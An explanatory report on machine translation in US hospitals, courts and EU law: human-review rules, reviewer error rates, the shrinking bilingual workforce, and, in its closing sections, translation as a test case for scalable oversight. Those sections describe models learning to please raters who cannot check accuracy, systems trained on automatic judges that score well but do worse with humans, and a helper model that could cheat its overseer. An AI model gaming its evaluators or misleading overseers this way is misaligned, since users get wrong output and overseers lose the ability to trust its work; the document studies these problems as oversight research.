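American hospitals must have a qualified human translator review machine translations of important text. This requirement comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Section 1557 bans several kinds of discrimination in health care, including discrimination by national origin. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has long treated a failure to help patients who know little English as national-origin discrimination. The section covers any health programme that receives federal money, so it applies to nearly every hospital in the country.

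The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, which lawyers cite as 45 CFR 92.201, deals with machine translation in paragraph (c)(3). A qualified translator must review the output if:

- the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

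Meeting any one of these conditions is enough to require review. "Do not stop taking the tablets if you feel better" contains no difficult words, but a mistake could harm the patient, so the nurse would need a reviewer. She wouldn't need one for a notice that the hospital café closes at six. Nguyen (2026) concludes in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, a law firm's analysis, that many health care documents are likely to meet at least one condition. Discharge instructions almost certainly do. According to *Title VI and Section 1557 Language Access Requirements* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025), HHS already considers discharge papers and consent forms important enough to carry a notice about free language help.

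When HHS first proposed the requirement, it wrote that every study it had reviewed found error rates too high for actual use, according to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*. The Federal Register (2024) contains the final rule and HHS's replies to public comments. Some commenters wanted a human to check every machine translation, and wanted hospitals to tell patients when they had used one. One cited a state health department website that had told Spanish speakers the COVID-19 vaccine was "not necessary", the same error as on Virginia's page. Insurers and some health care providers argued that machine translation could save money. HHS kept its three conditions as a compromise because it thought the technology still had "significant potential for error".

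### Who counts as a qualified translator

A qualified translator must have shown that they can write and understand both languages, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions*. They must also translate accurately and impartially, including any specialised vocabulary, and follow the profession's ethical principles, such as confidentiality. The definition names no exam or licence, so hospitals have some freedom in what proof they accept, but an employee's word is not enough. A nurse who grew up speaking Vietnamese at home may talk to patients well without having learned to write about blood thinners, and a patient's daughter may write excellent Vietnamese but not be impartial.

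The rule is much vaguer about the review itself. It doesn't require the translator to compare the translation with the English, or the hospital to record who checked what. A translator who reads only the Vietnamese is almost as unlikely as the patient to notice a mistranslation such as "Stop taking the tablets if you feel better", because it reads like a normal instruction. The rule also requires language services to be accurate, so a hospital couldn't easily defend a wrong translation by showing that someone had read it, although it might never find out about the error.

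### Emergencies and speech

The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (December 2024) is a legally non-binding letter that explains how HHS understands the rule. In one example, an ambulance worker has to treat someone urgently and has no other language help. The worker may use machine translation while looking for an interpreter, but a qualified translator must check the translation as soon as practicable. For text that doesn't need review, the letter advises hospitals to warn patients that the translation may contain errors.

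A later check can still prevent harm. If an app turned "I am allergic to penicillin" into "I am not allergic to penicillin", a translator might notice before the next dose. But the translator would need the patient's original words, and the app may not have saved them. The rule works better for ad hoc interpreters. In an emergency, a child may interpret until a qualified interpreter arrives. The qualified interpreter must then confirm or add to what the child and the patient said, and can do so without a recording by asking the patient again.

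It is unclear whether the review requirement applies to speech. HHS defines machine translation as "text-based", but adds that it sometimes has "an option for audio input or output". Youdelman and de Kervor, in their guide for the National Health Law Program, an American advocacy group, think the requirement covers speech as well as text. Nguyen thinks the federal rules don't clearly include or exclude AI interpreting. Most voice apps turn speech into text and then translate the text, which seems to fit the HHS definition, but a model that turns English speech directly into Vietnamese speech might not fit it.

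The answer may matter less than it seems, because another paragraph requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter whenever a patient is entitled to interpreting. An app doesn't qualify, because the definition describes a person with demonstrated skill and professional ethics. Reviewing a spoken translation before the patient hears it would also require someone to listen to both languages during the conversation, and that person could usually interpret instead. But patients may turn down an interpreter, and the rule is unclear about whether staff can then use an app without review.

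Some states have added their own rules. According to Nguyen, Texas requires health care providers to disclose their use of AI, and California requires a disclaimer on AI messages to patients if no human has reviewed the messages. A California bill pending in the state Senate in May 2026 would exclude unreviewed AI from the legal definitions of a qualified translator and a qualified interpreter.

### The federal government's move towards English

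While hospitals were preparing to follow the HHS rule, the rest of the federal government began moving in the opposite direction. On 1 March 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14224, which made English the official language of the United States. It also revoked President Clinton's 2000 order to help people with limited English use federal programmes.

The Department of Justice's *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224*, a memo from the attorney general dated 14 July 2025, explains how agencies should carry out the order. The department promised to phase out its own unnecessary services in languages other than English. It encouraged other agencies to consider which programmes they could legally run only in English, and to consider "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to save money.

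The memo asks agencies to translate essential information accurately but never mentions human review. It also recommends adding a note to translations stating that the English version is authoritative. The note may protect an agency from blame for a translation error, but it doesn't help a reader who can't check the English.

The Justice Department promised new guidance within 180 days, by 10 January 2026. It seems to have missed that date. In March 2026, its *Limited English Proficiency* (2025) page still said the department would replace the suspended materials "when new guidance is issued". The department had withdrawn its 2002 guidance a year earlier, and other agencies have since withdrawn theirs. The Department of Homeland Security rescinded its 2011 guidance on 14 July 2026, according to AILA's *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026).

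The order and the memo did not repeal the requirement for hospitals. The National Health Law Program's *Language Access is Mission Critical… and Still the Law* points out that they apply only to federal agencies, not to other organisations that receive federal money. Section 1557 also covers the health programmes that HHS runs itself. HHS must therefore have important machine translations reviewed in those programmes, while the Justice Department encourages other agencies to use machine translation and does not mention review.

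In October 2025, the court in Tennessee v. Kennedy struck down part of the 2024 rule, but the decision concerned gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections against national-origin discrimination. The review requirement was still in the government's online edition of the regulations on 20 July 2026.

Four days later, HHS changed its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination in federally funded programmes. Those rules had banned policies with discriminatory effects, even unintended ones. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports that HHS removed that ban, but only under Title VI.

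The change could still weaken the review requirement, because Section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI. In its memo, the Justice Department argues that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that the language people speak is not the same as their national origin. A hospital facing a penalty for an unreviewed translation could make the same argument about Section 1557. Even if the courts rejected it, HHS could enforce the requirement less often.

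### England and the European Union

England relies more on guidance. In 2018, NHS England advised people who arrange primary care to avoid automated online translation tools such as Google Translate, because nobody could assure the quality of the translations. Its May 2025 framework for improving translation and interpreting is also guidance, not legislation. The Equality Act 2010 bans discrimination by nationality and national origin but doesn't mention machine translation.

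The rules are stricter for the police, whose code of practice on detention requires them to arrange appropriately qualified, independent people to interpret for suspects and translate essential documents. For the courts, the Ministry of Justice sets many of its requirements for interpreters through contracts with interpreting companies, so it can change how far they may use AI by changing a contract, without a new law.

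In the European Union, Directive 2010/64 gives people suspected or accused of a crime the right to an interpreter and to written translations of essential documents, including the charges, any judgment and any decision to detain them. The translations must be good enough to keep the proceedings fair, and defendants must be able to complain if they aren't. Governments must also try to set up registers of qualified translators and interpreters.

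The directive sets a standard for the finished translation but doesn't mention machine translation, so it neither bans software nor requires anyone to review the output. A defendant who reads only the translation can't tell whether it meets that standard, and may complain about a clumsy translation while accepting a fluent one that gets a charge wrong. The directive also doesn't cover hospital patients or ordinary asylum claims.

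The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies certain AI systems as high-risk, including those that help officials examine asylum applications, and sets stricter requirements for them. A system can be exempt from this classification if it performs only a preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. Recital 53, part of the Act's introduction, gives the translation of initial documents as an example of a preparatory task.

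A recital can help judges interpret a law but can't override its articles, so a developer can't assume that every translation tool is exempt. If software mistranslates an Afghan applicant's word for "uncle" as "midwife" and the official concludes that she is lying, the translation has greatly influenced the decision. The recital's example makes more sense for sorting files, where an official only needs to know whether a document is a birth certificate or a bank statement.

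Classifying a translation tool as high-risk wouldn't necessarily lead to bilingual review, because the Act requires competent, trained people to oversee high-risk systems but doesn't specify that they must know both languages. Someone who doesn't know both probably can't oversee a translation properly, but an agency might think that training staff to use the software was enough.

### How many errors a reviewer has to catch

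HHS introduced its requirement with little evidence on how well review works. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies*, published more than a year later, notes that nobody had systematically examined the approach. The study compared ChatGPT-4o's translations of discharge instructions for children with the same translations after a professional had edited them, and with translations by professionals alone. The languages were Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali and Spanish. Linguists, clinicians and family caregivers rated the translations on five-point scales.

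Caregivers are useful judges because they can tell whether they would understand the instructions at home. But average ratings are a poor guide to safety. If 99 pages score 5 and one page with a tenfold overdose scores 1, the average is 4.96.

How good a reviewer needs to be depends on the language. If m is the share of machine-translated sections with a harmful error, and p is the share for professional translations, a reviewer who adds no errors has to repair at least this share of the faulty sections to match the professionals:

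1 − p/m

Martos and colleagues reported figures of 62% for Chinese, 66% for Vietnamese and 86% for Somali for discharge instructions in Seattle. The software already matched the professionals in Spanish, but a reviewer would have had to correct almost every section in Somali and might have preferred to start again. A newer system would probably need fewer corrections.

Translators sometimes miss errors in fluent text. In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, bilingual annotators scored machine translations much lower once they had notes on which errors to look for. The annotators were scoring translations, not correcting them, and the texts were unusually hard. But a hospital reviewer gets no such notes, and fluent wording may encourage them to read quickly.

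Records of corrections can't show how many errors reviewers miss. The error rates from the court in Orange County, for example, include only the errors that its reviewers found. If they missed as many errors as they found, the true rates would be twice as high.

A hospital could measure how well its review catches errors by planting some, as Oksanen did to test software. It could remove "not" from one translated page, change 5 mg to 50 mg in another and mix these pages in with a translator's usual work. If the translator corrected 18 out of 20 planted errors, the hospital would know that its review caught most errors of that kind. It would have to remove any that remained before a patient saw the page. Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, so the test would probably somewhat overstate how well the review works.

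Reviewers can also make errors harder to miss by reading each English sentence before the Vietnamese, which gives them some idea of what the translation should contain. If they read the Vietnamese first, they may accept a plausible instruction and then skim the English for confirmation. Numbers, negations and names are worth checking separately.

### When staff translate without telling anyone

A hospital can't arrange a review of a translation it doesn't know about. In Vieira's British survey, most of those who used machine translation at work did so on personal devices. The American rule doesn't apply in Britain, but an American nurse with a patient waiting is just as tempted to use her own phone.

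HHS's rule covers state and local health departments that receive federal money for their health programmes, so a translator now has to review machine translations of their important web pages. But a translator can't approve a translation widget's output in advance, because it can change at any time. A department could comply by having a translator correct the translated page and then publishing the corrected version. If its widget offers 90 languages, the department would probably have to drop most of them or limit the widget to unimportant pages.

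HHS has few ways to discover violations. It can investigate complaints, and Youdelman and de Kervor note that patients can sometimes sue. But someone who receives a fluent, mistaken translation has no reason to complain or sue. The people most likely to complain are those who received an obviously bad translation or none at all.

### Does mandatory review delay translation?

The main objection to requiring review is that patients may get no translation while they wait for a reviewer. Slator's *Researchers Propose Roadmap for Integrating AI Translation in Healthcare* quotes researchers who warn that patients "face unsafe care" because hospitals rarely translate discharge instructions in time. If review takes two days and a patient goes home this afternoon, the nurse may hand over the instructions in English.

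The rule doesn't let a hospital avoid review by handing out an untranslated English sheet, because it also requires language help to be timely. HHS declined to set a deadline, writing in the Federal Register that timeliness depends on the circumstances but that help must not come so late that it effectively denies someone a service. A hospital may still think the English sheet is safer for itself, because it wouldn't stand out in the file as evidence of a specific mistake, as a mistranslated sheet would.

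If hospitals have too few translators, editing machine translations could shorten the wait considerably. In an invented example, a translator takes 20 minutes to translate a page and 8 minutes to edit a machine version, so in an 8-hour day they can finish 24 pages from scratch or 60 by editing. If 40 pages arrive each day, a hospital with one translator would fall 16 pages further behind every day if they worked from scratch, but could keep up if they edited. The wait would shorten much less if most of the two days were spent waiting for someone to open an email, or if the translator worked only on weekdays.

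Jue, a doctor at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, recommends going through the discharge instructions with a qualified interpreter by phone or video while the patient is present. The interpreter can explain them within minutes and the patient can ask questions, and the hospital can send a reviewed translation a day or two later. The patient may forget part of the conversation before it arrives, so the interpreter could have them write down the most urgent points, such as the dose and the symptoms that mean they should come back.

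If no interpreter is available either, what the rule allows is less clear. A patient well enough to go home is seldom in the kind of emergency the December 2024 letter describes. But the letter's reasoning would support giving them a machine translation with a clear warning and the English printed beside it, then having a translator check it the next day. If the translator found an error, the hospital could phone the patient with an interpreter. HHS could help by stating in its guidance whether hospitals may do this.

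The case for an exception to the review requirement is much stronger for Spanish than for Somali, but HHS's rule treats all languages alike. HHS could instead let hospitals skip the review in languages where their software had passed a test on their own documents. That would free translators to work on the languages where they are most useful. But hospitals would need to repeat the test whenever the software changed, and a hospital that wanted to save money would have a reason to choose easy documents and lenient judges.

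## Whether a society with fewer bilinguals can still check its translations

A hospital can follow a rule that requires human review only if it can find a qualified translator. Machine translation might gradually make that harder, by the following steps:

1. Software translates almost for free, so employers pay less for language skills.
2. Fewer people learn another language well.
3. Fewer people notice when a translation is wrong.
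4. Because fewer errors come to light, people trust the software more and check it less.

Enrolment in language courses has already fallen, but enrolment is a poor measure of how many people can check a translation, since many of them never took a course and many who did still can't check one. A casual bilingual, such as a porter who picked up some Vietnamese from friends, would probably overlook the missing "not" when glancing at the nurse's Vietnamese instruction. A heritage speaker, who grew up speaking Vietnamese at home, would notice the error if somebody read the sentence aloud, but may never have learned to read the language well. An advanced learner, who has studied it for years, could read the sentence but might not know the everyday names for symptoms. A professional translator would compare the instruction with the English.

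Falling enrolments mainly reduce the number of advanced learners, since heritage speakers come from immigrant families. Professionals come from both advanced learners and heritage speakers. Losing casual bilinguals may not matter much, since only highly proficient visitors noticed the errors of meaning in the museum experiment.

### Jobs and pay

The first step has the best evidence. In a 2025 study, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google Translate became an app in 2010. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. Frey estimates that this prevented about 28,000 translator jobs from being created between 2010 and 2023, which is a large number for an occupation with 73,900 jobs in 2025.

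Places that use Google Translate heavily may differ in other ways that affect translators. The researchers tried to separate the app's effect from these differences with an instrumental variable, an outside factor that affects how much people use the app but shouldn't affect translators' jobs in any other way. They also ran placebo tests, checking for the same pattern where the app couldn't have caused it. The finding still depends on how good the instrument was.

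A study of millions of job advertisements found that employers in areas with heavy use of machine translation posted significantly fewer jobs requiring Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, although the drop was smaller in IT and engineering. The drop probably matters more for the argument than translators' own jobs do, because few students learn Spanish to become translators, while many hope it will help them in nursing or sales.

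The number of jobs for interpreters and translators in the United States is now falling. The official estimate was 78,300 in 2023, according to Slator, and 75,300 in 2024, according to the Maryland Office of the Deaf and Hard of Hearing. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators* gives 73,900 for 2025 and projects 2% growth over the next ten years. These are separate yearly estimates, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

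According to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, translators typically earn less than the average wage for the whole economy, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives a median of $60,170 for interpreters and translators and $50,980 for all jobs. Both could be right if the newspaper compared translators with the mean wage, which very high earners pull up. The bureau's figure also combines translators with interpreters and excludes the earnings of the self-employed, who hold 28% of the jobs.

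Freelancers seem to have lost the most. A Czech subtitler told the Financial Times that a large agency used to offer $5 per minute of video for translating from scratch, but offered $1.50 for correcting a machine version. To earn as much per hour, he would have to work more than three times as fast. A translator in Taiwan said checking a machine translation thoroughly was harder than translating, because he had to examine both texts at once.

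The newspaper also reports that experienced translators are refusing this work, less skilled people are replacing them, and more companies are dropping the human check. These claims are based on interviews rather than a count. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) likewise describes reports of translators leaving as anecdotal, and cites Durban (2022), who stresses that the top of the market still needs high-quality translators. If the reports are typical, though, low pay is making checks worse even where the number of bilinguals hasn't changed.

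### More speakers, fewer learners

If the second step means that the country has fewer bilinguals, it is false for the United States. *Language Use in the United States* (Dietrich and Hernandez, 2022) reports that the number of people who spoke a language other than English at home rose from 23.1 million in 1980 to 67.8 million in 2019. USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* gives 74.2 million for 2025, or 22.9% of everyone aged five and over. Of those 74.2 million, 63.1% said they spoke English "very well", or about 47 million people. A demographer quoted in Civil Beat's *A Growing Share Of US Residents Speak A Language Other Than English* (2025) attributes the increase to immigration.

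The census records how well people say they speak English but doesn't measure how well they speak other languages, so a person who lists Vietnamese may use it only to chat with a grandmother. It also misses most advanced learners, because someone who studied Russian for six years but speaks English at home counts as an English-only speaker. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Multilingualism* points out both problems, although it reports that the share of adults who are multilingual rose from 9% in 1980 to 17% in 2021. These figures could stay the same even if classroom learning collapsed.

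Immigration also changes which languages people know. Between 1980 and 2019, the number of people speaking Italian at home fell by 67%, German by 44% and Polish by 38%. The number of Chinese speakers grew more than fivefold and the number of Telugu speakers more than fortyfold. These changes partly match the need for people who can check translations, because the families who need a leaflet in Telugu also raise children who know Telugu and English. They are less helpful to a company that receives contracts in German.

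A new community is also short of bilinguals, since it needs the most translation when few of its members know English well. In 2025, 85.2% of people who spoke Hindi at home also spoke English very well, compared with 44.4% of Vietnamese speakers. The fall in the number of Italian speakers shows that the supply of bilinguals can shrink again when immigration slows. A country with few immigrants and few language students would lack both sources of bilinguals.

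How much the number of speakers matters depends on how common the language is. If a share s of the population speaks it, the chance that at least one of k people in a room does is:

1 − (1 − s)^k

In 2019, about 13.5% of Americans spoke Spanish at home and 0.5% spoke Vietnamese. If speakers were spread evenly, a courtroom of ten people would have a 77% chance of including a Spanish speaker and a 5% chance of including a Vietnamese speaker. Halving the number of Spanish speakers would cut the first figure to about 50%. Hardly any courtrooms would have had someone who could notice a translation error in Vietnamese, even before such a decline. In reality, speakers tend to live near each other, so the chance is much higher in some towns and close to zero in others.

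Such chance listeners can matter. A Virginia court interpreter told Law360 (*Non-English Speakers Find Justice Can Be Lost In Translation*) that errors often pass unnoticed because nobody else in the room speaks both languages. In one case, a man charged with the attempted murder of a police officer was told in Spanish only that he had hurt an officer.

### Why courts lack interpreters

More speakers don't automatically mean more professionals. The Judicial Council of California's *California Court Interpreter Workforce Study* (2025) shows how large the gap can be. In the table, the figure for Korean interpreters comes from The Korea Daily's *Korean Court Interpreters Shortage Hits California Courts*, and "qualified" means that an interpreter has passed the state's exams:

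| Language | Speakers at home in the US, 2019 | Qualified court interpreters in California | Interpreted court events with a qualified interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1,075,000 | 54 | 97% |
| Persian | 457,000 | 11 | 63% |
| Tagalog | 1,764,000 | 6 | 55% |
| Portuguese | 846,000 | 8 | 51% |
| Arabic | 1,260,000 | 10 | 38% |
| Punjabi | 322,000 | 3 | 28% |

The council estimates that the ten languages with the greatest need, including American Sign Language, require at least 75 more interpreters in total, 17 of them for Arabic. The country has more than a million Arabic speakers, so a lack of people who know some Arabic can't be the cause of that shortage.

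The exam is one obstacle, as its pass rate used to average less than 10%, whereas more than half of candidates pass California's bar exam. The low rate suggests that many bilinguals overestimate their skill, though the exam may also be too hard, and the council is considering a review of the pass mark. A training programme for people who had narrowly failed raised their pass rate to 21%.

Low pay is another problem for court interpreters. A certified freelance interpreter gets $566 for a full day in federal court, but California's standard rate is $350. Interpreters in Northern California planned a walkout in October 2026, complaining of low wages and poor remote interpreting, according to *S.F. court interpreters set to walk out today over ‘unfair labor practices’* (Solinsky Duryea, 2026). Nebraska hasn't raised its rates since 2004, according to MultiLingual's *Nebraska Courts Grapple With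 Interpreter Shortage as Demand Surges*.

Demand for interpreters is also rising. In New Mexico, people requested about 50,300 hours of court interpreting in fiscal year 2025, more than twice as many as in 2021 (New Mexico Administrative Office of the Courts, *State courts face increasing requests for interpreting services*, 2026). Cook County, which includes Chicago, has fewer than 30 full-time court interpreters (Austin, *Court Interpreter Shortages Leave Defendants Waiting for Justice*, 2026).

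None of this shows that machine translation caused the shortage. California's courts employed 799 interpreters in 2021–22 and 673 in 2024–25, but they gained more contractors than they lost employees. A subtitler who has lost work to software also can't simply move to a courtroom, because interpreting requires different skills. More worryingly, about a third of the interpreters are 65 or older, and only 3% are under 35. If courts let the profession shrink because software seems good enough, and later discover that it isn't, rebuilding the profession will take years.

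Hospitals often make do with bilingual staff as interpreters. *Experiences of NICU healthcare workers serving a high-risk population* describes a newborn unit on the Texas border. In the study, 17 staff members spoke Spanish, but only three were certified medical interpreters. Several colleagues who spoke a little Spanish tried to check the others' interpreting. According to *Nurses' Experiences of Working With Healthcare Interpreters*, clinicians can wrongly assume that a bilingual nurse knows the medical terms in both languages.

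### Auditing a system and checking a case

A society doesn't need many experts to find out whether a translation system makes errors. They can read a random sample of its output. If p is the share of translations with an error and d is the chance that a checker spots an error, each sampled translation has a chance pd of revealing one. The chance that a sample of n reveals at least one is:

1 − (1 − pd)^n

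If 1% of translations contain an error, checkers who miss nothing need to read 299 translations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If they catch only half the errors, they need to read 598, which would take one bilingual person about 20 hours at two minutes per short message. The sample can stay the same size whether the system produces a hundred thousand messages or a billion, but each language needs its own sample and reader.

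The checkers also have to know what share of errors they catch. If they believe they spot every error but really spot half, they will stop after 299 translations with only a 78% chance of having seen one. It also matters which errors they miss. They might catch every wrong number but never notice when a polite form of address becomes an insult. The formula doesn't account for this difference, and the checkers would never find the insults, however large the sample.

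Auditing a sample of translations does very little for the patients whose own instructions are wrong. Suppose a hospital hands out 100,000 translated sheets a year and 1,000 contain a serious error. A sample of 598, read by people who spot half the errors, would catch about three of them. The hospital might then fix the software, which would help later patients, but the other 997 people would still go home with a sheet that contains a serious error.

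Somebody has to check each sheet to protect each patient. At eight minutes a sheet, that would take seven or eight full-time translators, which a large hospital might be able to afford. Nobody could do the same for all machine translation. At 250 words a page, checking the trillion words that Google translates each month would take about 3.6 million people working full time. Checking everything was just as impossible before language enrolments fell, so a society has to choose which translations to check however many bilinguals it has.

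### Better systems, reviewers abroad and AI checkers

Better translation systems need fewer checks on individual translations. If software makes one serious error in 10,000 sheets, a hospital can reasonably use its translators' time elsewhere. But auditing such a system takes more work because errors are harder to find. Even perfect checkers would need a sample of almost 30,000 translations for a 95% chance of seeing one. And without bilingual people to rate the output, nobody would know that the system had become so good.

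Reviewers could also work from abroad. Vietnam has far more people who read Vietnamese than any American city does, and a reviewer in Hanoi is awake when a night nurse in Kansas needs help. Reviewers abroad will also tend to make different mistakes from the software, unless they just send back a chatbot's answer. Lower wages would make the service cheaper, but a hospital would still have to test reviewers' skill and protect patients' records. An asylum applicant may have good reason to refuse a reviewer in the country they fled.

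Courts have been slow to use even remote interpreters within their own state. Video accounted for 3% of interpreted events in California in 2023–24, although the Judicial Council wants more of it. The supply of reviewers abroad may not last, because translation software lowers the reward for knowing languages there too. According to the Financial Times, new translation projects on large online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, and much of that work had gone to people in poorer countries.

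AI is the fastest and cheapest checker, and is available at any hour. Its main weakness is that it can share the translator's errors. It could still make scarce bilinguals far more productive by selecting which translations they check. In Metzger's test on Pali, the 10% of translations that the stronger models scored worst contained about 82% of the major errors. A person could read the 10,000 worst-scored of the 100,000 hospital sheets in about 1,300 hours, less than a year's work. If the Pali result held for these sheets, about 180 of the 1,000 wrong ones would still get through, plus any that the reviewer missed.

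Bilingual people would also have to audit the AI checker, ideally by reading some of the sheets it passed. This is a small job in Spanish, but in a language with three qualified interpreters it could take much of their time. The checker is also likely to perform worst in such languages.

### Whether post-editors keep their skill

All of these arrangements rely on translators who mostly correct machine output. Interviewees in *A technology-oriented mapping of the language and translation industry* (2026) expect translators to supervise translation software critically, though only 11 of the 26 were translators or interpreters. It is unclear whether people can stay good at supervising the software if they rarely translate from scratch.

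Post-editing machine translations could plausibly strengthen or weaken the ability to check them. A post-editor who reads both texts closely gets constant practice in comparing them, and sees far more text than a translator working alone. But a post-editor can also accept a fluent suggestion without deciding what each phrase of the source means, which a translator starting from the source has to do. Someone who entered the profession as a post-editor may never have learned to make those decisions.

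Pavlović and Antunović break post-editing into three abilities: finding errors, telling necessary changes from unnecessary ones, and making the changes well. A translator who lost the first ability but kept the third would produce polished text that still contained the machine's mistakes.

The existing research doesn't settle the question. *Does GenAI Reliance Undermine Translators' Roles and Identities?* finds, from 41 interviews and 268 survey responses, that over-reliance on generative AI harms translators' roles, especially in tasks that require expertise. But people's accounts of their work don't test their skill. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development* (Lesznyák, 2026) uses a better method, following trainees over time, but trainees are still acquiring skills that experienced translators might be losing. The Financial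 Times uses "de-skilling" mainly to mean that skilled people are leaving and the job is becoming routine, not that individual translators are getting worse.

A direct test would be to randomly assign experienced translators to spend a year either post-editing or translating from scratch, and compare how many planted errors each group found before and after. Until someone runs that test, employers could have post-editors translate a few pages each week before seeing the machine's version. This would give the translators practice, and comparing the two versions would show the employer some of the errors the translators might otherwise have accepted.

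## Translation as a test case for overseeing AI one cannot evaluate

People increasingly rely on many kinds of AI work that they can't judge. A manager may approve software that a model wrote in a programming language she doesn't know, and an investor may follow an analysis he couldn't repeat. AI safety researchers use "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise such work. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues want these methods to work even when a model has information its supervisors lack or is trying to mislead them.

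Developers often train a model by asking people to rate its answers, training a second program to predict the ratings, and then adjusting the model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. If the raters can't distinguish good answers from ones that only look good, the model can learn to produce the latter.

Suppose a company trained a Spanish-to-English translator this way, with raters who read only English. Their rating R would depend on the translation y but not on the Spanish. Training would then try to maximise something like:

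E[R(y)] − βD

E means the average, D measures how far the model has drifted from its original version, and β sets how much that drift counts. Without the second term, the model could get the highest ratings by translating every letter as "Thank you for your kind message." *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) describes a real case in which too much training on predicted ratings produced repetitive and offensive summaries, and a penalty for drifting helped. But the penalty doesn't reward accuracy. "Marta has returned the keys to Elena" reads as well as "Marta has not returned the keys to Elena", so these raters would have no reason to prefer the correct one.

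In the 2018 survey by Martindale and Carpuat, a clumsy translation sharply reduced trust in the system and a misleading one did not. A developer who trained a system only on such ratings would correct its clumsy wording but not its misleading sentences. Real translation systems also learn from human translations, which limits this problem.

### How selection finds a judge's blind spots

A judge's mistakes can do harm even when no model is being trained. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes a translation contest in which ten language pairs had no human reference translations. To make substitutes, the researchers had seven models translate 3,277 documents in up to 26 ways, scored the results with quality-estimation software, and, for each document, kept the translation that ranked best on two of the scores.

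A program that identifies languages then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine of these were false alarms in Indonesian, but most of the rest were fluent Russian or Ukrainian. Of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Choosing the highest-scoring translation from a large pool was enough to cause these errors, even though nobody had designed the models to fool the scorers.

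Choosing the translation that most resembled the other top candidates left 87 flagged documents, partly because several candidates in the same wrong language supported one another. The researchers solved the problem by subtracting a penalty from each suspect translation's quality score F:

F − 3p

Here p is the language identifier's confidence, from 0 to 1. The number of flagged documents fell to zero with almost no loss in estimated quality. This worked because the researchers knew which error to look for and had a separate program that could recognise it. A missing "not" is much harder to detect automatically.

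The scorers could all tell usable translations from broken ones, which is the main reason they agreed closely across all the candidates, with correlations of 0.79 to 0.87, and had seemed reliable. Among the best translations from the previous year's contest, the strongest scorer had a correlation of only 0.50 with human ratings, and the weakest 0.07. Correlations tend to shrink when all the translations are good, but a developer has to choose between good translations.

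Developers can also train a system directly on an automatic judge's scores. Kocmi and colleagues report that some teams in the 2025 contest used one of the contest's own automatic judges as a training reward. Tencent also trained on automatic scores, which may be why its system ranked first automatically in all but one language pair and did considerably worse with human raters.

### Christiano's Klingon problem

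Bilingual raters could correct such mistakes. Paul Christiano's *Unsupervised translation as a safety problem* (2020) describes a hypothetical case without any such raters, in which developers have plenty of English text and plenty of text in Klingon, an alien language, but no translations between them and nobody who knows both. They train one model on all of it, and it becomes fluent in both languages. It has probably learned enough to translate, but the developers still need a way to train it to translate as well as it can.

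A good translator would also have to express uncertainty, for example by explaining that a word refers to a small animal, perhaps something like a frog. Methods for learning to translate without paired texts already existed, but Christiano objected that they couldn't express such uncertainty, might not use everything the model had learned, and worked only for translation.

Human ratings fail because the raters don't know Klingon. Another proposed method is debate, in which two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Suppose they disagree about whether "qapla" means a great success or only a minor one. Each can quote Klingon sentences containing the word, but the judge would have to combine weak evidence from many sentences. The debaters might also disagree about what the other words in those sentences mean.

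The same difficulty arises whenever a model's judgment rests on patterns in a huge amount of data and no short argument can justify it. Christiano gives the example of a model with an intuition that a business plan will make a lot of money. People who ignore such advice may fall behind competitors. If they follow it, they may be able to judge the model only by its results. A model rewarded for measured results may learn to improve the measurements at the expense of what people want.

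Christiano suggests training a second model as a helper, in three steps:

1. A person who knows no Klingon tries to predict the next word of a Klingon text, using the helper's explanations.
2. Developers adjust the helper so that the person's predictions improve.
3. The person uses the same helper to judge translations, and developers train the translator on those judgments.

A reader of the essay pointed out that the helper could cheat. If the next word in a list of fruit is the Klingon for "pineapple", the helper could give the person that word, or invent a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. The prediction would be right, but the person would have learned nothing about the text. Small errors could also survive, because calling "qapla" a minor success might hardly change anyone's predictions. Christiano says the plan depends on favouring the right kind of helper from the start,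 which nobody had a credible way to do, and calls it a "vague hope".

Another reader proposed scoring a Klingon translation by the probability that a Klingon-trained model assigns it after a passage that is already translated. This would reward translations that fit the context, but the most likely continuation isn't always faithful. If most Klingon warriors return borrowed swords, a translation that drops the "not" from "has not returned the sword" could score higher than the correct one.

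Current models translate many language pairs when asked, so getting translations from them has proved easier than the essay might suggest. But they learned partly from human translations, and bilingual people confirmed that the results were good. Developers could get closer to the Klingon problem by training a model to flag uncertain translations in some languages, then testing whether it still does so in a language left out of that training. If it did, they would have some reason to trust it in a language nobody can check.

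### Supervision by non-experts, graded by experts

Cotra proposed a way to study how people can oversee AI they cannot evaluate, while experts can still grade the results. Researchers pick a task at which a model could outperform one group of people but not another, and ask the less capable group to get good work out of the model. This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups. One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French, supervised by people who know only one of the languages and perhaps have a dictionary.

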